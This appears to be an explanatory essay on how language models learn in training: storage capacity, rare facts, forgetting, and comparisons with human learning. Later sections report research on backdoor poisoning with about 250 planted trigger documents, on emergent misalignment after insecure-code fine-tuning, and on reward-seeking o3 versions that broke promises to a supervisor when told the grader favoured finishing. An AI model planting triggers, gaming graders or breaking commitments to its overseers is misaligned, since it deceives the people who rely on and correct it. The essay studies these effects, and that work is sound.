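A model's storage capacity is a separate limit. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured it by training small models on random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried exactly 11 bits. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting the training data had to come from memorization. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, even though each model trained for a million updates. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

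Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter from experiments with invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in another family of small transformers. Training may not find the most efficient way to store data, so all of these are lower bounds on what the weights could hold. A weight stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information.

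We can extrapolate these figures to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters and compare them with its 33 trillion training tokens. At 17 bits per token, the text is about 560 trillion bits. That overstates how much the model would have to memorize, because much of any text is predictable from general knowledge of language. The last column therefore counts only 2.5 bits per token, roughly what Instella-MoE still failed to predict at the end of pretraining.

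| Bits per parameter | Capacity (trillion bits) | Text ÷ capacity at 17 bits per token | Text ÷ capacity at 2.5 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 440 | 64 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 175 | 26 |
| 3.6 | 5.8 | 97 | 14 |
| 16 (upper bound) | 26 | 22 | 3 |

With the figure of 3.6, the text exceeds the model's capacity about a hundredfold. This is a long extrapolation, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 80,000 times larger than the largest model in the random-token experiments and uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. But even the upper bound leaves room for less than a twentieth of the raw text, so training must compress most of it into general patterns or lose it. The model can still store a great many individual passages. (How often it must see a fact to store it is another matter.)

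Running out of capacity may even help a model generalize. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, predictions on new text began to improve only once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a model that can't store every example separately has to share information across examples. Models trained on the largest datasets completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen, so the completions came from general patterns, not memory.

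### Surprises that remain

Even unlimited storage and a perfect search would not bring the loss to zero. The best possible prediction for a fair coin is 50% heads, which gives an average loss of one bit per toss. A model that predicts 90% heads has a higher average loss, 1.74 bits. Text contains many similar choices, such as the name of a new character or the last digit of a phone number. The loss that remains even with the best possible prediction is called the irreducible loss.

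Such a floor is mathematically certain to exist, but its height is an estimate. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates the floor at 0.593 bits per byte for predictions based on at most 512 bytes of text, by extrapolating from the losses of published models. Under the same conditions, the base version of Kimi K2 reached 0.638 and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.682. If the estimate is right, the best possible predictor would have a loss only 7% lower than Kimi K2's. That 7% could still matter a great deal, because an average over all text gives little weight to the few tokens on which a difficult argument depends.

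The floor also depends on the text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) found that fiction and poetry are less predictable than children's stories. An estimate of the floor based on the losses of trained models can't distinguish true randomness from patterns that training fails to find. For example, an ordinary network trained only on the answers to a 100-bit parity problem predicts them no better than chance, so its loss stays at one bit per answer, although a short program could predict every one.

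## Do rare examples get lost among trillions of tokens?

Even very rare patterns recur in 33 trillion tokens. The table shows how often a pattern would appear during DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining if every batch had the maximum 94.4 million tokens.

| One appearance per | Appearances in training | Average updates between appearances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 million | less than 1 (94 appearances per batch) |
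| 1 billion tokens | 33,000 | 11 |
| 100 billion tokens | 330 | 1,060 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 33 | 10,600 |

If the appearances fall at random, about one gap in 20 is more than three times the average. A pattern that appears 33 times will therefore typically have one or two gaps longer than 30,000 updates.

A sentence of 20 tokens makes up about one five-millionth of such a batch, but its effect depends on which weights it uses. A weight that every sentence uses gets its gradient from all 94 million tokens, so one sentence hardly matters. But in the table that converts tokens to numbers, each token has its own row, and only batches containing that token produce a gradient there. Averaging over the batch makes a rare token's gradient tiny, but Adam's step size hardly depends on the size of a weight's gradients, so the sentence can still change that row noticeably.

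With the Adam settings from *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), one appearance after a long gap moves such a weight by about six times the learning rate in total, regardless of batch size. This ignores the small constant that prevents division by zero, which matters if the gradient is small enough. Weight decay at the rate in the earlier example would remove only about a fifth of that movement over the next 10,600 updates.

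Most weights lie somewhere between these extremes, so we can't calculate whether a model will learn a rare fact. Experiments suggest that this depends on how many times the fact appears, how far apart the appearances are, how much the model forgets between them, and whether other examples teach the same thing.

### How many exposures does a fact need?

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared language models' answers to trivia questions with the models' training data. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a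 third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question.

Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on those questions. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents caused the higher accuracy.

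They estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That estimate now looks too high, mainly because they assumed that the training data would stay about the same. At the time, the largest models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has since trained on roughly a hundred times as many. If the added text mentions facts in similar proportions, a fact that once had 10 relevant documents now has about 1,000. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a much lower 2024 estimate that a trillion parameters could store every fact in the public database Wikidata after 100 passes through the data.

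Researchers can count a model's exposures to a fact exactly if they invent the fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of imaginary people. The previous section's estimate of 2 bits per parameter comes from these models, which reached it after 1,000 exposures to each fact. After only 100 exposures, they still stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Unrelated text made a much bigger difference. When it made up seven of every eight training tokens, the model stored only a twentieth as much after 100 exposures to each biography. Even after 1,000 exposures, it stored slightly less than it had after 100 without the unrelated text. Adding a special token to the start of each biography cut the 20-fold loss to twofold, apparently because it let the model distinguish text worth storing from the rest.

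Lu and Zhang ran a similar test in ordinary web text. They scattered biographies of 20,000 invented people through a training set of a billion tokens, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Their model, with about 42 million parameters, rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures. The once-per-trillion pattern, which appears 33 times, would be in the middle of that range. But a person who appeared 33 times in their run came up about every 900 updates, while the once-per-trillion pattern comes up about every 10,600.

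The average loss is a poor guide to rare facts. If equal numbers of facts appear 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times, the most frequent group supplies half of all the appearances and the rarest group 0.2%. When Lu and Zhang trained with an emulated 4-bit number format, the loss on web text was only about 2% higher than with a 16-bit one, but the model needed 52% more exposures to recall the same share of facts. (The figure was 30% when they tested both models in the 16-bit format.)

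A model's recall of facts can even get worse while its loss improves. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that continued training for 100 passes through a set of documents. Its loss on the documents fell and then leveled off, while its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

### What happens between exposures?

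In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how models learn and forget individual facts. They resumed training saved OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, ten times at intervals of 100 updates. Each exposure quickly raised the log probability of the correct words, but part of the gain faded before the next one. A 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than a 1-billion-parameter one, but models late in training gained no more than models at an earlier stage.

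The gain faded in proportion to the logarithm of the time since the last exposure. In the larger model, each tenfold increase in the number of updates erased 14% to 26% of the original gain.

A simple model shows why the spacing between exposures matters. Suppose each exposure adds the same gain, gains from separate exposures add up, and each gain loses a quarter of its initial size with every tenfold increase in the number of updates since the exposure. Each gain is then gone after 10,000 updates. The table shows the accumulated gain just before the next exposure, after a long period of training, in units of a single exposure's initial gain.

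| Updates between exposures | Accumulated gain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 108 |
| 100 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

In this model, longer training at the same spacing doesn't help, because old gains vanish as fast as new ones arrive. Chang and colleagues argue that real training has a similar limit, which they call the learnability threshold. They extended their curves for the 7-billion-parameter model and projected that the gains would disappear after about 70 billion to 1 trillion tokens. A pattern that appears once per trillion tokens would be at or beyond that limit. However, they tracked forgetting for only about 1,500 updates, or 6 billion tokens, so the projection extends far beyond their data.

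The threshold also depends on batch size. With batches one-sixteenth as large, the projected threshold fell to between 2 and 9 billion tokens, so forgetting seems to depend partly on the number of updates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches are more than 20 times the size of OLMo's. At OLMo's batch size, 70 billion tokens is about 17,000 updates, which is more than the average number of updates between appearances of the once-per-trillion pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training. If the threshold is counted in updates, the model might therefore be able to learn the pattern. But each exposure probably has less effect in a larger batch, so the question remains open.

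Repeated exposure to identical copies of a passage gave a larger immediate gain than exposure to paraphrases, but the gain faded faster, and the two ended at about the same level. Timing may also matter. *LMEnt* (2025) found that a fact's frequency alone did not determine whether a model learned or forgot it, and that the share of facts learned was highest in the last 20,000 updates.

A model may still have a fact in its weights when it can no longer answer questions about it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact after another. When the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but could no longer give it in answer to any question, the fact still kept about 69% of its original gain in log probability. Many of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead, so the model was at least partly failing to retrieve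 the old one.

### Competition and sharing

A fact can appear thousands of times in training without the model learning it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mix of 80% web text and 20% biographies of 320,000 invented people. Over 512 billion tokens, each biography appeared about 3,000 times, or once every 170 million tokens. The model recalled almost none of them. When biographies made up more than about 30% of the data, recall began to rise steadily, even in much shorter runs.

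They explain this as competition for limited storage. For example, a birthday in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies has 67,200 possible values, so storing it takes about 16 bits and saves up to 16 bits of loss each time it appears. The benefit of each stored bit therefore depends on how often the fact appears. A small model lowers its loss more by storing common patterns in web text, unless the birthday appears often enough to compete. Larger models have room left after learning the common patterns, so they can store facts that appear less often. This also explains why the model memorized more biographies in total when Gu and colleagues removed some at random, even though it had fewer to learn from, because the remaining ones appeared more often.

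Training on one example can also help a model learn others that share a pattern with it. Almost any English sentence gives the model some practice in English grammar, so it gets far more exposures to a grammatical rule than to any one sentence. But examples that a person would treat as the same may have little in common for a model.

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted invented facts into the training text of a small English–Arabic model. When the model answered questions in one language, an exposure to the fact in the other language helped only 0.9% as much as an exposure in the same language. At that rate, a thousand Arabic documents would help with an English question about as much as nine English ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure rose to 5.9%.

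To find the cause, the researchers trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to the tokens. Seeing a fact in one copy did essentially nothing to help the model learn it in the other. When matching tokens shared half of the values that represent them inside the model, an exposure in the other copy was worth 83% as much as one in the same copy. These models trained on far less text than the largest current ones, which may share more between languages. Still, the number of times a fact appears in the data can greatly overstate the number of useful exposures.

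### Does the count or the share matter?

If rare examples got lost among other text, a fixed number of planted documents should have less effect in a larger training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

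A hundred documents did not produce the behavior, but 250 did so reliably at every model size, although their share of the data fell by a factor of more than 20:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share of planted text | Average spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |

The earlier findings help explain this result. All the planted documents teach the same rule, so each is another exposure to it. Ordinary text rarely contains the phrase, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the rule. A spacing of a billion tokens is also far below the forgetting limit that Chang and colleagues projected.

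We can't assume that 250 documents would be enough to plant a behavior in every model. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviors, and more complex ones may need more examples. They did not test whether the behaviors would survive the later stages of training that turn a model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a planted behavior. Their largest run was also less than 1% as long as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Among 33 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be about 130 billion tokens apart on average, which is within the range where Chang and colleagues projected complete forgetting.

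Other experiments found that an example's share of the training data does matter. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They found that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters memorized this material less well when trained on the larger set, and that a model can forget inserted text that stops appearing during training.

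The results probably differ partly because Wei and colleagues kept the model size fixed when they enlarged the data, whereas Souly and colleagues mostly increased both together. Larger models learn more from each exposure, which can offset the dilution. This can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, with similar results. The material also differed. Many similar texts about other people interfere with learning a biography, but almost none interfere with learning a rule tied to an unusual phrase.

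In a fine-tuning experiment, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* found that the effect of planted examples depended on their share of the data, not their number. However, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that planted examples with little effect on their own can take effect once clean, contrasting examples are added.

### Broad effects from a short fine-tuning run

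A small set of examples can dominate a fine-tuning run. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, the whole dataset would be only a sixteenth the size of one of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches. The resulting model sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It didn't occur when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not the cause.

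A model could fit the 6,000 examples by learning something narrow, such as writing insecure code, or something broad, such as acting like a malicious assistant. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found evidence of a broad change inside the model. Fine-tuning shifted its internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions. The original model's activity on a question also helped predict how misaligned the answer would be after fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning partly amplifies tendencies the model already had, which probably takes far fewer examples than creating them.

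The change in the weights can be very small. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites experiments that produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to one weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

The effect has limits. Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and later work also found that the effect varied across questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* notes that affected models can still refuse directly harmful requests. Zhang, Weckauff and their coauthors tried several learning-rate schedules but found none that clearly kept the model better aligned at a similar training loss. Other researchers have looked for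 narrower solutions by adding a penalty for changing the original model's probabilities. The broad change may therefore not be the only way to fit the examples, but ordinary fine-tuning seems to produce it easily.

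## How does training differ from one person learning or reasoning?

In a training update, the model computes probabilities, the training program calculates the loss and its gradient, and the optimizer changes the weights. None of this corresponds to a person studying examples, noticing what they have in common, forming a hypothesis and deciding to act on it. People often imagine that process when they hear that a few thousand examples of insecure code made a model hostile in unrelated conversations, and they ask how the model would figure that out. Updates can still produce something that looks like a learned rule, as a much simpler skill shows.

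### Closing a quotation mark

In the programming language Python, a piece of text can go between single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. A person who learns this rule can state it, explain the reason for it and apply it every time from then on.

Suppose a network has two internal signals when it reaches the end of the text. The first is +1 if the opening mark was double and −1 if it was single. The second is +1 if the text contains an apostrophe and −1 if it doesn't. The second signal is a useful clue because programmers often put words like "don't" in double marks. We can assume that it points to the right mark in three quarters of the examples. The network multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Both weights start at zero, so each mark starts with a probability of 50%.

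In this network, each example changes both weights by the learning rate times the probability that the network gave to the wrong mark. A weight rises if its signal pointed to the right mark and falls if it pointed to the wrong one. With a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients averaged over large batches, training goes like this:

| Updates | Weight on opening mark | Weight on apostrophe | Probability of right mark if apostrophe clue is right | Probability of right mark if it misleads |
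|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 52% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 65% | 56% |
| 100 | 2.06 | 0.55 | 93% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 4.42 | 0.57 | 99% | 98% |

The opening mark always points to the right answer, so every example increases its weight. Three examples raise the apostrophe clue's weight for every one that lowers it, so at first that weight grows half as fast. It levels off at around 0.55, where the errors the clue makes worse balance the errors it reduces.

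A person who had understood the rule would ignore apostrophes. Training has no step that compares two explanations and rejects one, and the only record it leaves is a pair of numbers. A real network starts with random weights, so it also has to develop the signals themselves through the same kind of correction.

### What a trained network does with the mark

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found a mechanism for this task in a real network (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, which left few enough connections to trace.

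An early layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it makes the matching mark more likely. The mechanism has nine connections. When Gao and colleagues froze everything else in the network at its average activity, the mechanism still closed the text correctly. When they removed only the mechanism, performance fell sharply.

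A second mechanism shows how a network can match a rule on most examples and still depart from it on others. To close a list in Python, the network must predict one closing bracket, or two if the list is inside another list. A person would count the open brackets, but the network averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens and predicts two if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the network to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed in the same way.

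Forcing most of the weights to be zero made these mechanisms much easier to trace. For the same loss, the mechanisms in an ordinary network were about 16 times larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models can be explained on their own, which is not true of ordinary models.

### The opposite mistake

A trained model could reason even if the update rule that produced it doesn't. Assuming otherwise confuses a system with the process that shaped it, a mistake the Astral Codex Ten essay criticized. For example, the modular-addition network uses trigonometry to add, although the optimizer that trained it contains none. To find out whether a model reasons, we have to examine what it computes.

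Yann LeCun makes a better kind of criticism in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*. His objection is about the trained system, so evidence about that system can settle it. He argues that intelligent inference requires searching among possible solutions, and that a pure language model only produces one token after another. He accepts that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and select the best, but considers this a very primitive form of search. LeCun may be underestimating how much a model can search in its written reasoning, where it can try an approach and abandon it.

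### Three levels of learning

Much of the confusion comes from using "learning" for changes at three different levels.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | The parameters | Until further training alters them |
| Learning within a prompt | The model's internal activity | While the prompt is in use |
| Written reasoning | The text the model reads as it continues | While that text is in use |

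In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives an early example of in-context learning, which is learning within a prompt. A model was given a list of house prices and floor areas and continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to numbers it had never seen. It did this imperfectly, without any change to its weights.

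A model most resembles the imagined person when it reasons in writing. It can write that a piece of text opened with a double mark, propose a rule, test it on another line and drop it. It is then reasonable to say the model is "figuring it out", although the written steps may not be the only cause of its answer.

Amodei places learning within a prompt somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, objected that if models learn so well from a prompt, companies shouldn't need to build special training environments to teach them particular office software. Amodei replied that the aim is for models to generalize, not to cover every skill. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of text and generalized poorly. Models began to generalize with GPT-2, which trained on a broad sample of the internet, and he expects the same from a broad range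 of reinforcement learning tasks. This answers the objection only if skills from those tasks carry over to new software, and Patel doubts that they carry over well enough.

### How updates come to select deliberation

Reinforcement learning connects reasoning and training, because the updates make the model's written reasoning more or less probable. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a math problem. It checks its work in four of them and gets three of those right. It gets three of the other 12 right.

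GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt's score with the group average. Six of the 16 attempts are right, so the average is 0.375, and a right answer counts as +0.625 and a wrong one as −0.375. The method usually rescales these numbers, which doesn't affect the comparison. The four attempts with a check add up to 3 × 0.625 − 0.375 = 1.5, and the other 12 add up to 3 × 0.625 − 9 × 0.375 = −1.5. The update will tend to make checking more common, even though checking itself earned no points.

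The method assigns credit crudely, discouraging the one careful attempt that failed and encouraging the three unchecked ones that succeeded. A student who solves a problem can often say which step mattered, whereas the method identifies it only by averaging over many attempts. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel points out that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while GRPO has a model try each task hundreds or thousands of times. He also says that one reason companies pay experts to write out example solutions is that the model needs some initial success.

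So a model may deliberate because deliberation raised its scores, and the process that selected the deliberation still involved none.

### Is reward the model's goal?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a finished model won't necessarily aim for reward just because training keeps whatever earns it. In his example, a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. It doesn't strengthen a desire for reward unless thoughts about reward were among those computations. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", which makes it less tempting to imagine something the robot enjoys.

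Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, so selecting for high reward needn't produce systems that pursue it. If the robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training also selects for reaching the goal and for approaching red objects. He adds that evolution didn't produce animals whose aim is to pass on their genes.

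This argument rebuts the claim that reward must become the goal, but it is weaker as a prediction that reward won't. Turner notes that he had not analyzed systems that start from a pretrained language model, as most now do. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already produce reasoning about the grader that the updates can strengthen.

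Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain why scores alone don't determine which motives a model develops. A coding model that earns reward for passing tests might aim to pass the tests, to get reward, or to be deployed so that it can pursue some long-term goal. It might also have a collection of narrower habits. All of these can lead to the same behavior in training, and the updates depend only on behavior. Which one develops therefore depends on other things, such as which patterns pretraining made likely and which are simplest to represent. If some of the tests are wrong, the motive that developers wanted is at a disadvantage, because a model that satisfies the faulty tests scores higher than one that writes correct code.

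The best way to tell these motives apart is to test them where they would lead to different actions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used fine-tuning instead of putting these claims in the prompt because models often recognize such prompts as tests and answer accordingly.

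Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behavior depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's supposed preferences also tended to become more influential during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. The trend was much stronger in some evaluations than in others.

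Højmark and colleagues agree with Turner that a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all, but their results show that reinforcement learning can increase a model's sensitivity to reward. Their method can't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that values it as a means to something else, and versions with safety training might behave differently.

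### How much experience does each learner get?

A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour will have encountered around 200 million by adulthood, by Patel's estimate. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives a range for people, which we can compare with the 33 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. (Tokens are a little shorter than words, but this hardly matters here.)

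| Person aged 20 | Words encountered | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Grew up hearing little speech | 30 million | 1.1 million |
| Grew up hearing a lot of speech | 200 million | 165,000 |
| Also reads two or three books a week | 400 million | 83,000 |

When Frank wrote, the gap was three to five orders of magnitude, and larger training sets have since widened it.

If we count separate occasions for learning instead, the person comes out ahead. Someone aged 32 has lived for about a billion seconds, and a large pretraining run makes only 100,000 to a million updates. One of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches contains 94 million tokens, which a person would need about eight years to hear. In those eight years, what the person learned in the first year can help in the second, whereas the whole batch produces a single update. (Within one document, the model can still use what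 came earlier, through learning within the prompt.)

In a conversation published by AIhub, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, treats each fixation of the eyes as one training example. A person makes up to 10 billion fixations in a lifetime and has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, which works out to about 10,000 connections per example. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Relative to its number of connections, a model therefore gets far more experience than a brain does.

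In an interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton adds that a chatbot with a trillion connections knows far more than a person with 100 trillion, which suggests to him that it has a better way of putting knowledge into connections. The comparison alone doesn't show this, because the chatbot was also trained on perhaps 100,000 times as much text as a person has read, and a synapse may not be equivalent to a parameter.

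### Could the brain's size explain the gap?

Larger models usually learn more from each token, so a brain with 100 trillion connections might need less text because of its size. Patel tests this with a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of training many models in their 2022 work on the Chinchilla model. It predicts the loss as a fixed minimum plus two terms, one that shrinks as the number of parameters grows and one that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

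When engineers divide their computing budget optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term in the loss is about 0.82 times the data term. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter term would vanish, and the data term could grow to 1.82 times its original size without raising the loss. The data term is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.28, so the same loss would require 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data, which is far short of 100,000 times less.

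The calculation assumes that the formula still holds for models far larger than any in the original experiments, trained in the usual way. The essayist Gwern questions this assumption in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He suggests that enormous networks trained on small, varied datasets with very high learning rates might reach solutions that generalize much better, and that human brains may work like this. He presents the idea as speculation and describes how researchers could test it. If it is right, the formula describes only current training methods, and a bigger network trained differently may not follow it.

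### Does evolution supply a head start?

Amodei proposes that pretraining belongs between evolution and human learning. Language models start from random weights, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. On this view, comparing a model's training with one human lifetime is unfair because evolution has already done part of the person's learning. Frank mentions the related theory that infants have built-in knowledge of objects and of other beings that act.

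The argument holds only if evolution passed on enough information to replace trillions of tokens, but the genome is small. Its three billion letters carry two bits each, for a total of 750 megabytes. At 16 bits each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters would take up more than 4,000 times as much space. Evolution also has no direct way to store what animals learn. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) points out that each generation's learning is lost when it dies, and that reproduction only slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits.

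But a small genome can specify a very good learner. Karpathy's 200-line program contains no list of likely letter combinations, only a procedure for learning them. Patel thinks evolution contributed this kind of procedure, and compares its role to choosing the settings and the loss function for training. If he is right, the head start is mainly a better way to learn rather than stored knowledge, and we still need to know what makes it better.

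Patel also objects that a head start should stop mattering once a model has finished pretraining. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but models still need huge numbers of examples for each new skill. Hinton reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *CBMM10 Panel* (2023), a discussion at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. He said that people had been comparing an MIT student with a blank network, and that the difference in efficiency is much smaller when the student is compared with a large language model on a new task.

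Hinton had in mind a model that gets a few examples in its prompt, while Patel is describing the data needed to build a skill into the weights. Both can be right, since a model may pick up a task quickly from a prompt and still need thousands of training examples before it performs the task reliably without examples in its prompt.

### Do the senses supply the missing data?

LeCun argues that the gap disappears if we count everything a child sees. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and says that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone. Reaching that figure in 16,000 waking hours would require 1.7 megabytes per second.

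Gwern replies that the raw amount of sensory data means little because most of it is redundant. Someone who sits in a room looking at a screen receives nearly the same image from one moment to the next. He notes that a few hundred or a few thousand tokens can usually represent an image, and that adding images to language models has not made them learn much faster from text. Patel estimates that a childhood of sensory experience is equivalent to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Even 100 billion tokens would be 1/330 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text.

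Both writers also note that blind or deaf people often have normal general intelligence. Deaf people who communicate through signing and reading may encounter far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence that people can do without sensory experience altogether, because most blind people hear, most deaf people see, and nearly everyone can touch and move things. As Frank points out, sensory experience also connects words to the things they refer to. Counting bytes doesn't measure how much that connection helps.

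### Do children choose better data?

A learner that can choose its examples may need far fewer of them. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" for every number above some unknown threshold between 1 and a million. Someone who chooses which numbers to ask about can halve the range each time and find the threshold in 20 questions. Someone who is given random numbers needs on the order of a million examples.

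LeCun describes infants who do something similar. At around eight months, a baby in a highchair will throw one toy after another to the floor and watch each one fall. By ten months, babies expect objects to fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them. He sees curiosity as a preference for actions whose results are hard to predict, the actions that teach the most. Frank notes that adults also help children by simplifying their speech and responding to what the children do, whereas a model in pretraining has no way to get clarification from the text.

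Gwern doubts that this accounts for much of the gap, because children's choices don't look very efficient. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random, learning it much more slowly than an adult would. Neither side offers a measurement. The threshold example shows how large the benefit could be in an ideal case, but children may get only a small part of it.

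### Do brains simply learn better?

The remaining possibility is that brains use a better learning method. The strongest evidence for this is indirect. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, and a 750-megabyte genome can't contain the missing knowledge. Patel points out that the gap also appears outside language. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, but training a model to do either takes vastly more data.

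Nobody has found the better method, however. Gwern observes that researchers have proposed many learning rules that brain cells could plausibly follow, but that all of them work at best about as well as backpropagation. Human brains also look much like enlarged primate brains, with no obvious new mechanism. Hinton said at the MIT panel that he had assumed for 50 years that making AI more like the brain would improve it, but had come to suspect that digital networks are the better form of intelligence.

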